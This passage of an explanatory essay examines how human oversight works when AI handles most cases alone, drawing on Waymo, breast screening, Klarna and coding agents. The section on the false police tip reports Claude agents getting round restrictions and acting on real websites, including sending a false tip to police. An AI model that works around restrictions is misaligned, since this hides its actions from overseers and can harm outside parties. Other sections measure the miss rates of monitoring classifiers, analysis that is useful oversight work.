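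The other incident was a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars stood still while waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

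Garicano's formula for how many machines one supervisor can look after gives an average, so it doesn't account for many machines needing help at once. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute, which is ample when requests arrive at random. But if one power cut makes 1,000 cars send a request in the same minute, the last car waits about seven minutes. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, points out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so assistants who treat each car separately may free them in the wrong order.

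Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue by sending fewer cases to people, and so relies more on the software's decisions.

It is harder to establish whether supervisory load per mile is falling. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage, but did not give the rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, states that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often assistants help. Motional, one of the seven, said that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These figures are shares of the total, so they do not show whether the total fell.

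Waymo's expansion may provide a better test. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo runs that many cars with far fewer assistants, that would be good evidence that the software needs less human help than before.

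### Breast screening

Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need both. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women, screened in 2021 and 2022, to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas on the images (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, 2026).

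*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. If the other 10% went to two, the average scan was read 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 times instead of twice, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), and the detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

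| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Doctors call the cancers in the second row interval cancers. They are the closest thing to a count of uncaught errors, although many were not visible at screening. One estimate, cited by ecancer, is that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier scan.

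Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal, but it did not establish the reduction in interval cancers claimed in the news release. The evidence that AI increased the share of cancers found at screening is statistically stronger.

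Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Longer follow-up should help to separate these two groups, and until then the benefit of the extra detections is uncertain.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so only the second reading was reserved for exceptions. A trial with 31,301 women, which ran from March 2022 to January 2024, came closer to supervision by exception. Under its AI strategy, nobody read the scans that the system rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers compared this strategy with ordinary double reading in the same women. The AI strategy cut reading workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to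 7.3 per 1,000. But it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for recalls.

According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, routine use of AI in Denmark's national programme reduced reading workload by 33.5%, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screenings and detection rose.

Neither Waymo's driving software nor the screening AI generates text, which limits what they show about generative AI. People can count these systems' errors because a crash leaves damage and most dangerous tumours eventually cause symptoms. The screening system also gives every scan a risk score, and a hospital can choose the score above which two people look at the scan. A language model that drafts a contract provides no such score, and a bad clause may do no visible harm for years. These systems show that modern AI can continue the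 historical pattern in a narrow task with a measurable outcome, but not how many other tasks are like that.

### Customer service at Klarna

Customer service is a closer comparison, because its chatbots write text. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an assistant built with OpenAI's technology in early 2024. The company reported that the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers could still choose to speak to a person.

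Those figures imply that one member of staff would handle about 3,300 conversations a month. The remaining 1.15 million or so would need about 350 people if they were of ordinary length. These conversations probably took longer, since customers with unusual problems have more reason to want a person. As at Cabot Bank, the share of cases a machine handles can therefore be a poor guide to the labour it saves.

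Klarna reported, from its own figures, that repeat enquiries fell by 25%, that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that they were as satisfied as they were with human staff. Repeat enquiries are a useful sign that the first answer failed, but counting them misses customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost in organising the work and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

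The reversal was therefore about how many people should be available for exceptions, not whether a chatbot could handle ordinary cases. It also shows that a firm can misjudge quality for more than a year while its published measures look good. Klarna published no error rate before or after the change, so its experience is weak evidence about risk, though it is good evidence of saved labour.

### How people supervise AI agents

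Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can approve each action or let the agent act without approval. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

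Some of the increase in interruptions may simply reflect the change in how users approve actions. A person who approves each step can refuse one without interrupting, whereas someone who approves everything automatically can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A count of interruptions leaves out the errors that nobody interrupted, so it cannot show whether users catch as many errors with automatic approval as they do when approving each step.

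Claude raised some of the flags itself. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In a separate sample of agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Approving each action was not a strong check to begin with. When Anthropic introduced an automatic alternative in March 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission. The alternative uses a second model to flag actions that go beyond what the user asked. It missed 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. If those rates are representative and one action in 1,000 overreaches, people who reviewed only flagged actions would see about five in every 1,000 instead of all of them, and about one overreaching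 action would go unflagged in every 6,000 actions.

### What repeated success does to checking

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people supervise an agent when nothing warns them of an error. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent set up to produce bad code in four of them. In two of those four, the code had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not detect, and in the other two it visibly failed the tests. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

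Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did not have the same difficulty noticing visible failures.

Most participants who missed a defect had looked for one. Participants made an extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 of these checks produced evidence of the defect. In one task, for example, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again revealed nothing, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise the problem. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks with resolved defects and 5.8 minutes on the others,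 a larger difference than the one in their confidence.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up in larger studies, it would be a problem for any reliable agent, because nearly all of the agent's errors would follow a run of successes.

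The study also found that the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they had completed three tasks and seen how their solutions had actually performed. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but previous experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experienced users in Anthropic's data may therefore not have been better at finding errors.

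These were short laboratory tasks with planted defects, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The success rate also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The 39% average is therefore not an estimate of what share of errors programmers catch at work.

### Checking before and after the task

If people stop checking each step, somebody still has to make sure that the work is right. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is useful because nobody has to watch it, but the less anyone watches, the more depends on the arrangements around it. In their account, checking moves to other points:

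- Before the task, someone decides which files, accounts and websites the agent may use, and which actions need a person's consent.
- During the task, software keeps a record and pauses the agent at chosen points.
- Afterwards, someone tests the result and repairs any damage. People whom the agent has affected also need a way to complain.

The timing of a check can matter more than its thoroughness. A person who reviews a payment after the agent has sent it can only try to get the money back. Shi and DiFranzo therefore want people to focus on actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone other than the user. They do not recommend requiring approval for every action, because constant requests lead people to approve them without reading.

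They also warn that the person who checks the work later may see too little to judge it. An agent may take dozens of steps and return a short summary that omits the step that mattered. If the agent also writes the tests and the explanation that justify its work, the checker has no independent evidence.

To see how developers handle this, they examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Forty clearly described how the agent's access to tools was controlled, and 37 described monitoring records. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop the agent, four described a check independent of the agent, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one gave affected people a way to challenge an action. The sample was not random, and the counts cover only what outsiders can verify. Companies may have many more controls that they do not publish.

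Moving the checks can reduce the total amount of checking. If someone spends ten hours setting an agent's permissions and the agent then does 1,000 similar tasks, the setup takes 36 seconds per task. An automatic test also takes little work to repeat. But the work of reading each result afterwards grows with volume, just as full review does. The paradox is therefore compatible with a large saving of labour if most of the checking moves to reusable rules and tests. Shi and DiFranzo do not measure the time involved.

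### The false police tip

In one case, Anthropic's checks on its own agents were too weak before, during and after the task. The company disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, that Claude had acted in ways nobody intended on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during both tests and everyday internal work.

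In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

In most of the incidents, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it. Under supervision by exception, a restriction is one of the few points where an agent might be expected to stop and call for a person. If the agent finds another route instead, the case passes as an ordinary one and nobody sees it.

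Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal. The error rate may have been very low, but it cannot be calculated without knowing how many tasks the agents ran. The delay is more troubling than the harm, because the company had built the model and had every reason to monitor it. A customer with less expertise might have taken even longer. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all internal evaluations. This restriction is in place before a task starts, so no one has to watch the agent, but it also rules out tests that require the real internet.

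### Conditions for leaving cases unread

At Waymo and in the breast-screening programmes, errors can be measured, the system signals when it is uncertain, and there is a fairly safe response when it does. The other deployments only partly meet these conditions.

| | How errors come to light | What signals doubt | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Crash reports | A request from the car | The car waits or pulls over |
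| MASAI | Cancers diagnosed after screening | A risk score | A second radiologist reads the scan |
| Klarna | Repeat enquiries and complaints | The customer wants a person | Staff take over |
| Coding agents | Tests and later bug reports | A question from the agent, or a flag from another model | The agent pauses |
| Agents on the open web | Logs, or complaints from outsiders | Often nothing | The agent may already have acted |

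Measurement has to come first, because a firm needs it to learn whether the other two are working, but it can be slow. MASAI's researchers waited two years to count interval cancers. An organisation that changed its AI model every few months would have replaced the system before such results were available.

Generative systems differ most in how they signal doubt, as the models' very different guessing rates showed. Klarna relied partly on its customers to signal doubt, which works when they can recognise a bad answer. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had to judge for themselves when to doubt the output, and mostly failed.

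Whether a system can stop safely depends on the task as much as on the machine. A Waymo car that pulls over on a quiet street inconveniences one passenger, but a hundred cars that stop during a power cut can block an ambulance. A coding agent that works on a copy of the program can pause safely at almost any moment, because its changes don't affect users until somebody releases them. It loses that protection once it can send messages or fill in forms on other people's websites.
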